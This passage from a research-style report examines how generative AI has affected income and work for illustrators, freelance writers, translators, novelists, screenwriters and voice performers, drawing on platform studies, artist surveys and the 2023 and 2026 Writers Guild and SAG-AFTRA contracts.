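These three figures can't all be right. Revenue is the average price multiplied by the number of orders, and 36% of the old price times 221% of the old orders gives only 80% of the old revenue. The mistake comes from treating changes in logarithms as percentages, which is accurate only for small changes. Converted correctly, the same estimates give a 47% fall in price, a 235% rise in orders and a 76% rise in revenue, which are consistent.

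The results are still uncertain. Each group contains only one category of picture, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of the leak from anything else that affected character drawings that autumn, such as a popular new game. The prices are also the lowest figure in each client's range, and the artist may have received a different amount.

If the estimates are roughly right, artists may have been better off. Zhang and colleagues think they were, and advise them to embrace the software. Artists who had registered before the leak won 97% of the completed orders, so newcomers with generators had not pushed them out. The growth came mainly from people ordering pictures for their own use, while commercial orders changed much less. Many of the cheap orders may therefore have been new business, and the average price could have fallen even if no established client paid less.

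But revenue is a poor measure of how well an artist is doing. Suppose an illustrator used to draw ten characters a month for 800 yuan each, and her business then changed in line with the market. She now draws about 33 a month for 420 yuan each, and her monthly income has risen from 8,000 yuan to about 14,000. If each drawing takes as long as before, she works more than three times the hours for 76% more money. If AI halves the time per drawing, her hourly pay is slightly higher than before. The study has no data on hours or on which artists used AI, so it can't show which of these happened.

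### Fear and reported loss

All four studies end by early 2024, and those of Pixiv and Mihuashi end in early 2023. For later years, the main evidence comes from surveys of artists, who are much gloomier about the future than about the past year.

The largest recent survey is by the Freelance League of Japan, which received 24,991 responses, more than half of them from illustrators. Amber V reports in *89% of Japanese artists consider generative AI “a serious threat”* that 88.6% of respondents regarded generative AI as a serious threat to their livelihood. About 12% had lost income to it. According to The Decoder, 9.3% had lost between a tenth and a half of their income over the past year, and 2.7% more than half.

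An illustrator may have kept all her regular clients this year and still expect to lose one to AI next year, especially if a friend has just lost a client. Creators also worry about AI for reasons other than lost work. The Japan Times (2023) reported that in a May 2023 survey of nearly 27,000 Japanese creators, 93.8% were worried about copyright infringement and 58.5% about losing their jobs.

The 12% figure may understate the losses. It combines only the two groups above, so it apparently leaves out anyone who lost less than a tenth of their income. A survey of working artists will also miss many who have already left the field. On the other hand, some respondents will have blamed AI for work they lost because a client ran out of money.

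The Japanese newspaper Nikkei and the Freelance Association surveyed about 300 illustrators, designers and other visual creators in March and April 2026. Over the previous year, 22% had lost income because of AI, 9% had gained and 49% saw no change, according to Asia Business Daily's *AI Impact*. A fifth of those who lost income, or about 4% of all respondents, said their sales had fallen by half or more. The most common explanation was that companies had used AI instead of commissioning them.

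Jiang and colleagues surveyed 378 professional artists, mostly in North America and Europe, between October 2025 and January 2026. Of these artists, 54% said AI had reduced their income, and 90% said it had reduced their opportunities to earn.

| Survey | Respondents | Lost income to AI | View of the future |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freelance League of Japan | 24,991 | About 12%, past year | 88.6% see a serious threat to their livelihood |
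| Nikkei and Freelance Association | About 300 | 22%, past year | 49% expect a further fall in income within three years |
| Jiang and colleagues | 378 | 54%, no period given | 61% negative about the future of their career |

Recruitment probably accounts for much of the difference. Jiang, who is also a professional illustrator, handed out flyers at an artists' convention and asked artists to share the survey through their own networks and social media. People who applied online had to show a portfolio or similar evidence that they were artists, but this did not ensure that they were typical. In the sample, 99% disliked generative AI. Jiang and colleagues warn that presenting the survey as a study of AI's effects on the workplace may have attracted people with strong complaints.

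If the true share of artists who have lost income is 12%, as in the League's survey, and they were twice as likely to respond as other artists, a survey would find 21%, which is close to the Nikkei figure. To reach 54%, they would have to be almost nine times as likely to respond. That seems a lot even for a survey that spread among friends, so some of the gap is probably real. North American and European artists may have been hit harder, and a question with no time limit also covers losses from 2023 and 2024.

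The League's large sample makes random error tiny, but if worried artists were more likely to respond, another 25,000 responses collected in the same way would have the same bias. The League also campaigns on the issue and wants the Japanese government to make developers disclose their training data, require labels on AI output and set up a system for sharing revenue.

cizucu's *The Disruption of Photographic Work in the Age of Generative AI* (2026), an article on a photography site, cites a survey by Britain's Association of Photographers in which 58% of respondents had lost commissions to generative AI. This figure counts lost commissions rather than lost income, so it would include a photographer who lost one job but filled the date with another and may have lost no income.

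### Using the tool that takes the work

Most of the artists surveyed by the League and by Jiang and colleagues avoid generative AI, but freelancers who compete for small jobs on global platforms often feel they have to use it. For *Using the Tool That Replaces You*, Hasan (2026) interviewed 30 of these freelancers in Bangladesh between May and August 2025, including 11 who worked in design and media. Ten of those 11 used generative AI in their work. Among all the interviewees, 21 used it, 16 said it was replacing freelance work, and 13 were in both groups.

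Most of the 16 expected AI to replace other people, such as beginners, those who don't update their skills, or workers in other trades. A web developer thought AI had been very bad for graphic designers, but that demand for web work was still high.

But they also described falling prices. One man said his fellow freelancers used to have an unwritten rule against designing a logo for less than five dollars. People now did it for one, two or three. He first blamed inexperienced freelancers who underbid, and then AI and template sites such as Canva. A woman who offered designs to clients said they could bargain her price down just by telling her, "I can do this with AI, too."

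Hasan calls this the adoption bind. If a logo sells for $5 and takes five hours, a designer earns $1 an hour. The first designer to use AI finishes in one hour and earns $5 an hour. Once everyone uses it, competition pushes the price down to $1, and they all earn $1 an hour again. A designer who refused to use AI would now get $1 for five hours. Each designer was right to adopt it, but as a group they have gained nothing unless clients order many more logos.

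This is one way prices could fall, but the interviews can't show how often it happens. Only three participants directly described pressure on prices, and none said that their own use of AI had lowered what they charged. Most participants were students whom Hasan found through personal contacts and Facebook groups. Still, the explanation is consistent with events on Mihuashi, where prices fell sharply and orders rose, and with studies of freelancing platforms, one of which found 17% fewer job posts for image creation after image generators arrived.

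Beginners are in the worst position. Simple logos and banners are the jobs that AI does most easily, and new designers rely on them to find their first clients and learn the trade. Experienced designers, who learned by drawing five-dollar logos, may be safe for now because they can handle work that AI can't.

### Who gains

Newcomers gained most visibly. On Pixiv, people who joined after NovelAI's launch made 89.5% of the AI illustrations, and they posted about 15 pictures a month while established illustrators posted fewer than two. On the stock-image platform, the total number of active artists rose by 47% even as the number of non-AI artists fell. Many of these sellers may earn very little, because the platform's catalogue grew faster than its sales and the average new picture became less likely to sell.

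Some established artists have gained by adopting AI. About 11% of the artists in Lin's DeviantArt sample used it, and those who had been on the site before the generator arrived then published 55% to 60% more works. Newer AI users published far more, in some cases hundreds of pictures a month, but each picture attracted fewer downloads. These counts do not show whether anyone's income rose. The 9% of creators in the Nikkei survey who reported higher incomes are more direct evidence that some artists profit, though they were outnumbered by more than two to one.

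Buyers have benefited. Customers of the stock-image platform had more pictures to choose from at the same price and bought many more of them. Goldberg and Lam measured quality with a program that uses older sales to predict how likely a picture is to sell. By this measure, new pictures, including those by human artists, improved, probably because the weaker sellers had left. On Mihuashi, people who could not have afforded a portrait of their favourite character before the leak could now order one.

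The sites also benefit, since they usually take a share of each sale. If a platform's total sales rise by 82%, it has little financial reason to object when human artists sell 28% less, at least until it runs short of the original work customers still want.

### Proving that a person made the picture

Artists who don't use AI may be able to charge more, but only if clients believe them. Makridis (2026), in *Creative Work in the Age of Generative AI*, argues that if audiences value human-made work, reliable proof of its origin becomes economically important. Artists often have to supply that proof themselves. In the Nikkei survey, 24% said clients had demanded evidence that they had not used AI.

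Several artists told Jiang and colleagues that they had become anxious about being suspected of using AI. One had seen other artists falsely accused, and now records the making of most pieces in case it happens to them too. Another said that people online look at pictures less to enjoy them than to work out whether AI made them. An accusation can do serious harm, because some publishers forbid AI, many conventions ban it from their artists' stalls, and an illustrator said art directors immediately blacklist anyone they catch using it.

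Pixiv and the stock-image platform put the duty on people who upload AI images, who must label them. The stock platform suspends the accounts of those who lie. Labeling works fairly well on the stock platform because all pictures there cost the same, so a false label brings in little extra money. In commissioned work, a client may pay several times more for a drawing made by hand, so sellers have a good reason to pass off AI images as hand-drawn, and artists who do draw by hand have a reason to keep sketches and recordings as proof.

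The hours this takes are unpaid, which is a real burden for an illustrator earning £12,500 a year, but they can be worth it. Some of the artists in the survey by Jiang and colleagues have clients who chose them partly because they don't use AI, and one illustrator and printmaker said its spread had "just brought me more customers".

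## Novelists, screenwriters, copywriters and translators

Writers began to face competition from AI when ChatGPT came out in November 2022, a few months after illustrators did. As with illustrators, the best evidence of writers' losses comes from online marketplaces such as Upwork and Fiverr, where clients hire freelancers to write product descriptions, proofread essays or translate brochures. These jobs often last only a few days, so a drop in demand shows up quickly. Novels and screenplays take months or years, and their writers' losses are harder to measure. Novelists have described their losses in a survey, and the screenwriters' union has negotiated rules on what studios may do with AI.

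### Fewer jobs for freelance writers

In *The Short-Term Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Employment*, Hui, Reshef and Zhou followed about 79,000 Upwork freelancers from January 2022 to April 2023. They compared people who offered writing, editing and proofreading with those in occupations that ChatGPT affected less. After ChatGPT's release, the writers' monthly jobs fell by 2% and their monthly earnings by 5.2%, relative to the others. Designers and other visual freelancers lost almost exactly as much after image generators arrived.

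The 2% figure is probably much too low. According to the same study, a writer's chance of getting any job in a given month fell by about 10%, and writers who got work took 4.7% fewer jobs. Together these imply a fall of about 14% in jobs. The 2% comes from a mathematical scale that economists use because it works with zeros. Changes on this scale are close to percentages only when the numbers are large, and the average freelancer in the study started one job every two or three months. The same arithmetic gives a fall in earnings of about 15%, though that estimate is much less precise.

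Hui and colleagues sorted freelancers by past jobs, past income, client ratings and hourly rate. Those who ranked higher on any of these measures did not clearly lose less than the rest. Some results suggest that they lost more, perhaps because they kept charging higher prices while a cheap substitute appeared. In Brookings' *Is generative AI a job killer?*, the same researchers say without qualification that the best freelancers suffered most, but their research paper calls the evidence for this only suggestive, and many of the differences are too imprecise to rule out chance.

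Demirci, Hannane and Zhu (2024), in *Who Is AI Replacing?*, studied what clients asked for rather than what freelancers got, using 1.4 million job posts from a large platform between July 2021 and July 2023. In the eight months after ChatGPT's release, posts for writing jobs fell by about 30% relative to posts for data entry, audio and video work. Estimates from other statistical methods ranged from 21% to 32%. The 17% fall in posts for image work mentioned earlier comes from the same study. Posts also fell more for the kinds of work that people searched for on Google together with "ChatGPT", which makes it more likely that ChatGPT was the cause.

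In *Winners and losers of generative AI* (2025), Teutloff, Einsiedler and colleagues give the most detailed breakdown, sorting more than 3 million freelance job posts into 116 kinds of work. They judged that in 12 of these, mostly writing and translation, someone without expertise could use a language model to do the job about as well as a freelancer. Posts for these 12 kinds of work fell by 24% relative to posts for 45 kinds in which language models gave little help.

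The losses varied widely by type of work. Job posts for "about us" pages on company websites fell by 59%, and those for property descriptions and similar writing by 52%. Posts for blog writing, a much larger category, fell by 20%. Posts for fiction writing, editing and explainer video scripts did not fall significantly. Demand for people to build AI chatbots nearly tripled, but copywriters who have lost blog clients can't easily become programmers. The estimates for single categories are rough, because demand in some may already have been rising or falling before ChatGPT.

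Almost all the lost work was in jobs of three weeks or less. There was no clear change in the budgets clients offered, but applicants per post rose by about 22% relative to unaffected work. Teutloff and colleagues found no sign that more people were applying, so roughly the same number of writers were competing for fewer jobs.

| Study | Data end | What it counts | Comparison group | Fall in writing work |
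|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hui and colleagues | April 2023 | Jobs each freelancer won | Less affected occupations | 2% as reported, about 14% from its other figures |
| Demirci and colleagues | July 2023 | Job posts | Data entry, audio and video | 30% |
| Teutloff and colleagues | September 2023 | Job posts | 45 kinds of work that ChatGPT helped with little | 24%, including translation |

### Why the estimates differ

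Even after the correction to the first figure, jobs won fell less than job posts. One likely reason is that most posts never lead to a job. In the data Demirci and colleagues used, as few as 25% did. Suppose clients publish 100 posts and hire 25 people, and the least serious clients account for 30 of the posts but only three of the hires. If those clients switch to ChatGPT, posts fall by 30% but hires fall by just 12%.

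Hui and colleagues also had no data on people who closed their accounts before April 2023. If the writers who lost the most work were the most likely to leave, the average loss among those who stayed understates the loss among all writers. Counting job posts avoids this problem because a client's post appears in the data whether or not a particular writer has left.

The result also depends on the comparison group. The averages that Demirci and colleagues report imply that writing posts fell by about 39% after ChatGPT's release, data entry posts by 21%, and audio and video posts by about 7% each. The three comparison categories together fell by about 12%, so writing fell by 30% relative to them. The relative fall would have been 22% against data entry alone and 34% against video alone. ChatGPT may have taken some data entry work as well, in which case the higher figure is closer to the truth.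 With only three comparison categories, an unrelated change in any one could have altered the result considerably.

The platform studied by Teutloff and colleagues was growing, with posts for unaffected work up 17%, so a large part of the 24% is growth that writers and translators missed. The researchers subtract 17 from 24 and put the actual fall in writing and translation posts at 7%, but the 24% is measured against the higher level that unaffected work reached. If unaffected work grew to 117% of its old level and writing and translation fell 24% behind it, they ended at about 89% of their own old level, a fall of about 11%.

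The data behind all these results end less than a year after ChatGPT's release, when clients had used GPT-4 for only a few months. The figures could reflect a brief reaction to a new product or the start of a longer decline.

### Translators

Translators had been competing with software for years before ChatGPT. Demirci and colleagues left translation out of their study because Google Translate and similar tools had already changed demand for it. A fall in demand after November 2022 therefore adds to earlier losses that none of these studies measures.

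Teutloff and colleagues did include translation, and found that posts for Western European languages fell by 23%. Posts for less common languages, such as Arabic and Hebrew, held up better, which fits with language models at the time working best in Western languages. Spanish was an exception, with no significant fall in posts for translation and localisation (adapting a text to a particular country). Teutloff and colleagues also cite a study by Qiao and others in which translators got fewer jobs at lower pay, while web developers, who could use the software to work faster, may have earned more.

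### Clients who choose by price

The longest study of a freelance platform suggests that the decline has lasted. Siddiq and Zhang (2026), in *Human Capital, AI, and Labor Commoditization*, followed 49,610 Upwork freelancers through 2.26 million contracts from January 2021 to March 2026. They used the 2023 exposure scores for language models, which rank translation highest of all the work on the site. After ChatGPT's release, demand for freelancers in the most exposed work fell by about 7% relative to demand for those in unexposed work, and the gap was 9.6% in the last year of the data.

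These percentages also understate the share of contracts lost. Siddiq and Zhang added one to each freelancer's quarterly number of contracts before calculating the change, again to deal with zeros. A translator who goes from two contracts a quarter to one has lost half her work, but on this scale she goes from three to two, a loss of a third. The distortion is large because more than half of the quarterly numbers were zero.

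Siddiq and Zhang mainly wanted to know whether AI has commoditised freelance work. Work becomes a commodity when buyers treat workers as much the same and choose by price. A client who needs a brochure translated might once have paid an experienced translator $50 an hour rather than a beginner $15, because the beginner's mistakes could be embarrassing. If both now start from a ChatGPT draft, the client may see little reason to pay the extra $35.

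To test this, they built a statistical model that predicts how much work each freelancer will get each quarter. It uses the freelancer's hourly rate and everything else on the profile, including skills, education, past jobs and client reviews. They then calculated how much each kind of information contributed to the prediction. After ChatGPT's release, the contribution of skills, education and reputation fell by 7.8% in the most exposed work, relative to unexposed work, and the contribution of the hourly rate rose by 1.1%.

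The 7.8% figure is less informative than it looks, because the contributions must add up to total predicted demand. Demand in exposed work fell, so at least some of the contributions had to fall too. The contribution of price could have fallen with the rest, but it rose.

A simpler comparison points the same way. In the year to March 2026, compared with unexposed work, demand in the most exposed work shifted about 8% more from the more expensive half of freelancers to the cheaper half, and the advantage of freelancers with strong profiles shrank about 10% more. Since ChatGPT's release, the overall shift towards cheaper freelancers was only about 3%, which is too small to distinguish from zero.

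Chance could explain either of these shifts on its own. Siddiq and Zhang randomly shuffled the exposure scores among the site's 102 kinds of work 2,000 times, repeating the calculation each time. A shift towards cheaper freelancers at least as large as the real one appeared in 12% of the shuffles, and a comparable loss of advantage for strong profiles appeared in 17%. Both appeared together in only 0.5%, so the combined pattern is more convincing than either shift alone.

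The study could also have missed some losses. Its exposure scores cover only text, so designers and illustrators count as unexposed or nearly so. Their losses to image generators make the losses of writers and translators look smaller by comparison. The study also leaves out freelancers who closed their accounts before March 2026. It has no data on individual clients, so it can't show whether existing clients started to care more about price or clients who cared about quality left the site.

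The scores may be a poor guide to who loses work. Creative writing scores higher than copywriting, yet Teutloff and colleagues found large losses in several kinds of commercial writing and no significant fall in fiction. A client can accept a dull "about us" page, but someone who hires a ghostwriter for a novel usually wants more than correct sentences.

### Novelists and their other work

Many novelists support themselves with the kind of commercial writing that clients have stopped ordering, so AI can reduce their income even if their books sell as well as before. For the survey published by the University of Cambridge, Collett questioned 258 published novelists in Britain between February and May 2025, along with 74 literary agents and people who work in fiction publishing. Of the novelists, 39% said generative AI had already reduced their income, for instance because they had lost other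 work that supported their writing. A larger share, 85%, expected AI to reduce their income in the future, and 51% thought it likely that AI would eventually replace their work entirely.

Some novelists also reported direct harm. They had found books on Amazon under their names that they had not written, and bad reviews that mixed up their characters' names in ways that suggested AI had written them. A reader looking for the real author can buy an impostor's book by mistake, which loses the author a sale and may put the reader off the author's next novel.

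Romance appeared to be in the most danger, with two-thirds of all respondents considering its authors "extremely threatened", compared with 61% for thrillers and 60% for crime. The respondents probably thought that these genres follow familiar patterns and that their readers get through many books. If they are right, AI threatens the novelists who have come closest to making a living from books alone, since full-time romance writers in the United States earn several times as much from their books as literary novelists do.

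But the ranking is based on opinions, including those of agents and editors, so it does not show that romance writers have lost more than others. Only 10% of the novelists in the survey publish their own books. Self-published authors sell mainly online, where they compete with AI-generated titles, so the survey includes few of the writers who may be most affected.

The 39% figure has the same weaknesses as the surveys of illustrators, including the risk that angry people were more likely to respond, and the published figures don't include how much anyone lost. General hostility to AI is less likely to explain the result, though, because four-fifths of respondents agreed that AI benefits parts of society, and a third of the novelists used it themselves, mainly to look things up. But 97% of the novelists were "extremely negative" about AI writing whole novels.

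### More books, and prose that readers like

AI could reduce novelists' income from books by filling shops with so many new titles that readers no longer find the ones people wrote, or by writing books that readers like just as much.

In *AI and the Quantity and Quality of Creative Products* (2026), Imke Reimers and Joel Waldfogel found that the number of new books released on Amazon roughly tripled after language models became widely available. Average quality, which they inferred from each book's uptake among readers, fell, though readers valued some of the additional books.

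How much a threefold increase in titles hurts existing authors depends on whether readers buy the new ones. If readers buy as many books as before and spread their purchases evenly, the average title sells a third as many copies. If almost nobody buys the new titles, established novelists lose very little. Falling average quality suggests that the second case is closer to the truth so far, but a new author without a following may still find it harder to get noticed.

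Whether AI can satisfy readers depends on how people use it. For *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books over Expert Human Writers* (2025), Tuhin Chakrabarty, Jane Ginsburg and Paramveer Dhillon asked both AI models and writers with graduate training in creative writing to imitate 50 award-winning authors in passages of up to 450 words. Readers then compared the passages without knowing which were written by AI. When the models worked only from instructions and examples, expert readers strongly preferred the human passages, while ordinary readers were divided.

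The researchers then trained ChatGPT further on each author's complete works, and the experts now preferred the AI passages, both as imitations and for the quality of the writing. The median cost was $81 per author, far less than a professional writer would charge, though that figure excludes the work of turning raw passages into a finished book.

A novel needs a plot and characters that hold together over hundreds of pages, which a 450-word passage does not test. The human writers were also imitating someone else, which most novelists don't do. The result is more worrying for those who do write in an established style, such as ghostwriters and authors who continue a dead writer's series.

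Readers may also care who wrote a book, whatever they prefer in a blind test. Kevin Duffy, founder of the British publisher Bluemoose Books, told Collett that his company would put an AI-free stamp on its covers. The novelist Tracy Chevalier expects price to matter more. She compares books written by people to hand-knitted jumpers, which most shoppers pass over for cheaper machine-made ones.

### What the Writers Guild has won

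American screenwriters negotiate through the Writers Guild of America. Its members went on strike in 2023, partly over AI, and the contract that ended the strike set rules for how studios can use AI.

Under the main rule, according to the Writers Guild of America's *Know Your Rights*, AI is not a writer, so nothing it produces can be "literary material", the contract's term for the scripts and other documents that writers get paid and credited for. A studio may still generate a script and give it to a writer to improve, but it must then treat the writer as the first writer of the screenplay and can't pay only the lower fee for a rewrite.

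Suppose a studio pays $100,000 for an original screenplay and $40,000 for a rewrite. Without this rule, it could generate a bad first draft, hire a writer to replace most of it at the rewrite rate, and save $60,000. With the rule, it owes the writer the full $100,000, so it gains little by generating the draft. Freelance illustrators who repair generated pictures have no such rule to protect their fees.

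Studios must also tell writers when any material they hand over came wholly or partly from AI, as Fortune's *Generative AI Hollywood screenwriters deal hints at future labor battles* (2023) reported. The rule on pay depends on this disclosure, because a writer who doesn't know that a draft came from AI can't demand the higher fee. Writers may use AI themselves if the studio agrees, but according to LAist's *Writers say AI terms in WGA deal set guardrails for the industry*, the studio can't require them to.

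These terms protect a writer's fee and credit, but they do not guarantee that studios will hire as many writers as before. A studio could hire one writer who uses AI where it once hired two, and still pay that writer what the terms require. A separate staffing rule helps a little by requiring certain television series to employ two writers during production in addition to the showrunner, the writer in charge of the series. From January 2027, the rule will cover more shows on pay television and streaming services.

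In April 2026 the Guild's members approved a new contract by 4,282 votes to 456, according to the Writers Guild of America East's *WGA Ratifies 2026 Minimum Basic Agreement with AMPTP* (2026). The contract runs until May 2030, four years instead of the usual three. Actors also approved a four-year contract in June, according to Dalton's *Actors' union approves 4-year contract with studios and streamers* (2026).

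The new contract keeps the 2023 rules on AI and adds one about training. If a studio licenses writers' work to train a commercial AI system that generates material, it must notify the Guild in writing, according to the Writers Guild of America's *Summary of the 2026 WGA MBA* (2026). The Guild can then ask to discuss the licence, including any payment to writers, but the studio does not have to pay them. Italy Meets Hollywood's *The New Four-Year Agreement Between Hollywood Writers and Studios* (2026) describes such payment as a key demand that the Guild failed to win.

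| Question | Position under the contract |
|---|---|
| May a studio generate a script? | Yes, but a writer hired to work on it counts as the first writer |
| Must it tell the writer? | Yes, if any of the material came from AI |
| May it require a writer to use AI? | No |
| May a writer use AI? | Yes, if the studio agrees |
| May a studio license scripts for AI training? | The contract does not settle this; a studio that does so must notify the Guild |
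| Must it pay writers for such a licence? | No, but the Guild can ask to discuss payment |

The Guild has reserved the right to argue that its contract or other law already forbids studios to use writers' work for training, so a studio that sells a licence could still face a challenge. The Guild's summary covers only licences, so it is unclear whether a studio has to tell anyone when it trains its own system on scripts it owns. The rule on first drafts applies only to AI material that nobody has published or otherwise used before, so a studio that adapts an AI-written novel already on sale may be free to treat it like any other book. This matters more as the number of such novels grows.

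The Guild spent most of its effort in 2026 on health insurance. Its health fund was short of money because treatment had become more expensive and a shrinking industry offered fewer jobs. To qualify for coverage, a writer now has to earn at least about $47,000 a year from work under the contract, and the threshold will rise to $53,773 in July 2027. A screenwriter earning just above the threshold who loses one small assignment, whether to AI or to a cancelled series, could lose her health insurance as well as the fee.

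## Actors and voice performers

AI can take work from actors in four ways. A producer may use a digital replica, an AI-made copy of a particular performer's voice or likeness, with the performer's consent, or may use one without it. A producer may also cast a synthetic performer, an AI-made character that is not a copy of one identifiable person, or use a generic AI voice, which is often good enough for narration and announcements.

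Performers' unions have bargained mainly over consent. That helps people whose faces or voices producers want to copy, but those people are often not the ones who lose their jobs.

| What replaces the performance | Who loses work | Would a consent rule prevent the loss? |
|---|---|---|
| Replica with consent | Mostly performers who would have competed for the job | No, because the person copied has agreed |
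| Replica without consent | Mostly the person copied | Partly, since some clients would switch to a generic voice |
| Synthetic performer | Whoever would have played the part | No, because the character copies no single person |
| Generic voice | Narrators and announcers | No, for the same reason |

### Copies of a real performer

*A voiceover artist earns nearly $5K a month renting her voice* (Royle, 2026), an American magazine profile, describes a performer who recorded her voice for AI companies in one day and now collects the money without further work. She consented and is probably better off, but other narrators may not be. Suppose clients use her replica for 100 jobs a month that would each have paid a narrator $200, and that she would have done five of them herself. She would give up $1,000 a month and earn nearly $5,000, while other narrators would lose $19,000.

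Shen Anyu, who narrates short videos in China, turned down a platform's offer of a single payment for the right to use an AI copy of his voice, according to *AI“偷”走我的声音* ("AI 'stole' my voice") (Lai and Zhang, 2026). He was tempted, but his wife objected, and he concluded that nobody would need to hire him if countless copies of his voice were on the market.

People had already copied his voice without asking. In November 2023 a friend sent him a film commentary and asked whether he had recorded it. He had not, but it had his pauses and habits of pronunciation. By then his rate had risen from two or three yuan per hundred characters of script to about ten. His parents heard the copied voice on well-known accounts and thought he had become successful, but his orders and income fell sharply as more copies appeared.

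A consent rule would help Shen only if he could enforce it. The video platforms have no dedicated way to report a stolen voice, and they can restore a video they took down once the uploader files a statement denying the infringement. Unlike a celebrity, whose voice the public would recognise, Shen has to prove that a voice is his. He belongs to a group of more than 400 voice actors with the same problem. He found a platform offering a model that sounded very similar to his voice and decided to sue. Even if he wins, some of his old clients may choose a generic voice rather than pay him again.

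In June 2026 more than 900 people in Britain signed an open letter against AI clauses in child voice actors' contracts (Knapp, 2026, *UK Agents and Actors Rally Against AI Clauses in Contracts*). A child's voice changes, so a long-running cartoon normally has to recast a young character every few years. If the producer can keep using a replica of the first child's voice, a second child never gets to audition, even if the first child's family consented to the replica.

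### Generic voices

Radio advertisers might not need a particular person's voice. Coats (2026), in *Study*, reports that AI and human voiceovers scored almost the same in a blind study of 1,326 weekly radio listeners, but that reactions diverged once listeners learned which was which. An advertiser who doesn't reveal the source can therefore save a narrator's fee with little risk of putting listeners off. A rule requiring advertisers to disclose AI voices might protect more of this work than a consent rule would.

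Some performers are trying to make generic voices on fair terms. Ethovox, a company that voice actors own and manage, is building a voice model from performers who agree to take part and get paid, under terms it has agreed with SAG-AFTRA, the American actors' union. This deals with the complaint that AI companies take recordings without permission. But if the model is good, clients can use it instead of hiring narrators, so one who refused to contribute could still lose work to it.

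### Tilly Norwood

The best-known synthetic performer is Tilly Norwood, a young woman generated by the British production company Particle6, whose founder, Eline Van der Velden, is a former actor. When the character became famous in autumn 2025, it had appeared only in short social media clips. These showed it delivering monologues to the camera, so it was unclear whether it could play a scene with other actors (Michigan Public, 2025).

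SAG-AFTRA responded that Norwood "is not an actor" and that its makers were using "stolen performances" to put actors out of work, as quoted in TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Refutes the Idea of ‘AI Actors’ Like Tilly Norwood*. Theft and job loss are separate complaints. If every performer whose work helped train the software had agreed and been paid by Particle6, nobody could call the performances stolen. But if a studio cast Norwood as the lead in a romantic comedy, a human actress would still miss out on the part. She might be a newcomer whose work was never in the training data, so nobody would have had a reason to ask for her consent.

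No actor has clearly lost a role to Norwood yet. Its first feature, *Misaligned*, was still in development in July 2026. According to CBS News' *AI actor Tilly Norwood set to star in first feature film*, Norwood plays an AI being that has no life experience of its own but can draw on other people's childhoods. Particle6 says it will employ human directors, writers and editors. The film might not have existed without Norwood, in which case there would have been no lead role for a human actor.

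Van der Velden argues that Norwood creates jobs. In CBS's *Tilly Norwood's creator insists the AI actor is creating Hollywood jobs*, she said that her team had grown sixfold since she turned to AI, and that the new staff include actors. Her hiring does not show what happens to employment elsewhere if larger studios copy her. On its *Tilly Norwood* website, Particle6 now calls the character an "awareness project" and denies that it is a replacement for anyone. In 2025, however, according to The A.V. Club's *SAG-AFTRA says AI "actor" Tilly Norwood is nothing of the sort*, Van der Velden was promising to announce within months that Norwood had an agent, whose main job would be to find roles for the character.

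### How much work performers have lost

The evidence is thinner for performers than for illustrators and freelance writers. Performers get much of their work through agents, auditions and previous clients rather than on sites like Upwork that record every contract. The most direct figures on their losses come from surveys by the National Association of Voice Actors (NAVA), an American non-profit.

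In the 2025 survey, nearly 15% of voice actors said they had lost work to synthetic voices, according to NAVA (2025). The share was 21% in 2026, according to NAVA's press release *Nearly 15 percent of Voice Actors Say They Have Lost Jobs* (2026), whose headline still gives the 2025 figure. The surveys received 1,305 and 1,379 responses respectively, so the rise of six percentage points is too large to be the result of random sampling error.

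But like the surveys of illustrators, these did not use random samples. NAVA, which campaigns for AI legislation, recruited respondents through social media, voiceover groups on Facebook and a contact list of about 4,000 people, according to its report *The State of Voiceover* (2026). A different mix of respondents in 2026 could explain some of the rise.

The 2026 figure counts only people who "knowingly" lost work. When asked how they found out, some said the client had told them a synthetic voice was faster and cheaper, some had heard a copy of their own voice in use, and some had stopped hearing from a client. The last group can't be sure that AI was the reason, and others whose clients went quiet may have answered no. The figure also counts a person who lost one phone greeting the same as one who lost a series of audiobooks.

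The 21% covers voice actors as a whole, so it can't show whether dubbing actors have lost more than people who voice commercials. It also leaves out performers who work on camera, such as background actors. For them, people usually quote employment totals, which include camera operators, carpenters and many others. Los Angeles County has lost more than a quarter of its film and television jobs since 2022, according to Duke University, and production jobs fell by over 35% between October 2022 and February 2026. Marketplace's *What AI is doing to jobs in creative fields* (2026) reported a broader estimate by the economist Joey Politano that American creative industries lost more than 200,000 jobs in four years.

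Much of the Hollywood decline has causes other than AI, such as the strikes and the end of the streaming boom. Suppose studios in a city cut filming from 1,000 days a year to 650 but still hire 40 extras a day. Extras lose 35% of their work even if AI replaces none of them. The number of extras hired per day of filming would be a better measure of replicas' effect, since it doesn't fall merely because studios make fewer films.

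### The film and television contracts

SAG-AFTRA's members struck for 118 days in 2023, partly over AI. The settlement let studios make digital replicas but required the performer's consent for many uses. If a studio scanned an actor for a film and used the replica to generate further scenes, it had to pay for the days the actor would have worked. Studios also couldn't count replicas of extras towards the number of union extras they had to hire each day. The settlement did not ban synthetic performers.

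The 2026 contract fills several gaps in these rules. The Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026) sets out the changes.

| Question | 2023 contract | 2026 contract |
|---|---|---|
| Do the rules cover a replica made from ordinary footage, without a scan? | Not explicit | Yes |
| What must a studio pay to use a replica it did not make itself? | Whatever the parties agree | At least the minimum day rate, plus residuals where a live performance would earn them |
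| May a studio use a replica to dub an actor into another language without asking? | Yes | No, for productions that start filming from July 2027 |
| What must a studio do before using a synthetic performer? | Notify the union and bargain | Notify and bargain on a strict schedule, with a commitment to use one only if it adds significant value |

The new contract also closes a loophole about changes to a finished performance. Studios may alter a performance without new consent if the result stays within what was "scripted, performed and/or recorded". Under the old wording, a studio could film a scene in which an actor's character forgives her brother, later write a version in which she curses him, and try to argue that the new lines were "scripted" too. Now a script counts only if the actor had received it by her last day on the scene.

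The dubbing rule lets an American actor decide whether her own voice is used to dub her into French. The person most likely to lose work is the French actor who would otherwise have dubbed her, and he has no say. If she agrees, perhaps for an extra fee, he loses the part even though the rule was followed.

Other new clauses limit who can see a replica. If a studio sells one, it remains responsible for how people use it unless the union approves the buyer. A studio must have a business reason to scan someone, but it doesn't automatically have to reveal that reason. During a strike, studios may not use a replica if the use requires consent and the performer could refuse to work, since they could otherwise keep filming with copies of the strikers.

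Studios agreed to give notice of licences for AI training and to discuss them, as they had in the Writers Guild contract, but neither contract guarantees payment.

### Before casting a synthetic performer

The 2026 contract essentially defines a synthetic as an AI-generated character that convincingly appears to be a human performer, fills a role for which the studio has hired no one, is not recognisable as a particular performer, and is not voiced by a person. A character with a generated face and a human actor's voice therefore falls outside the definition.

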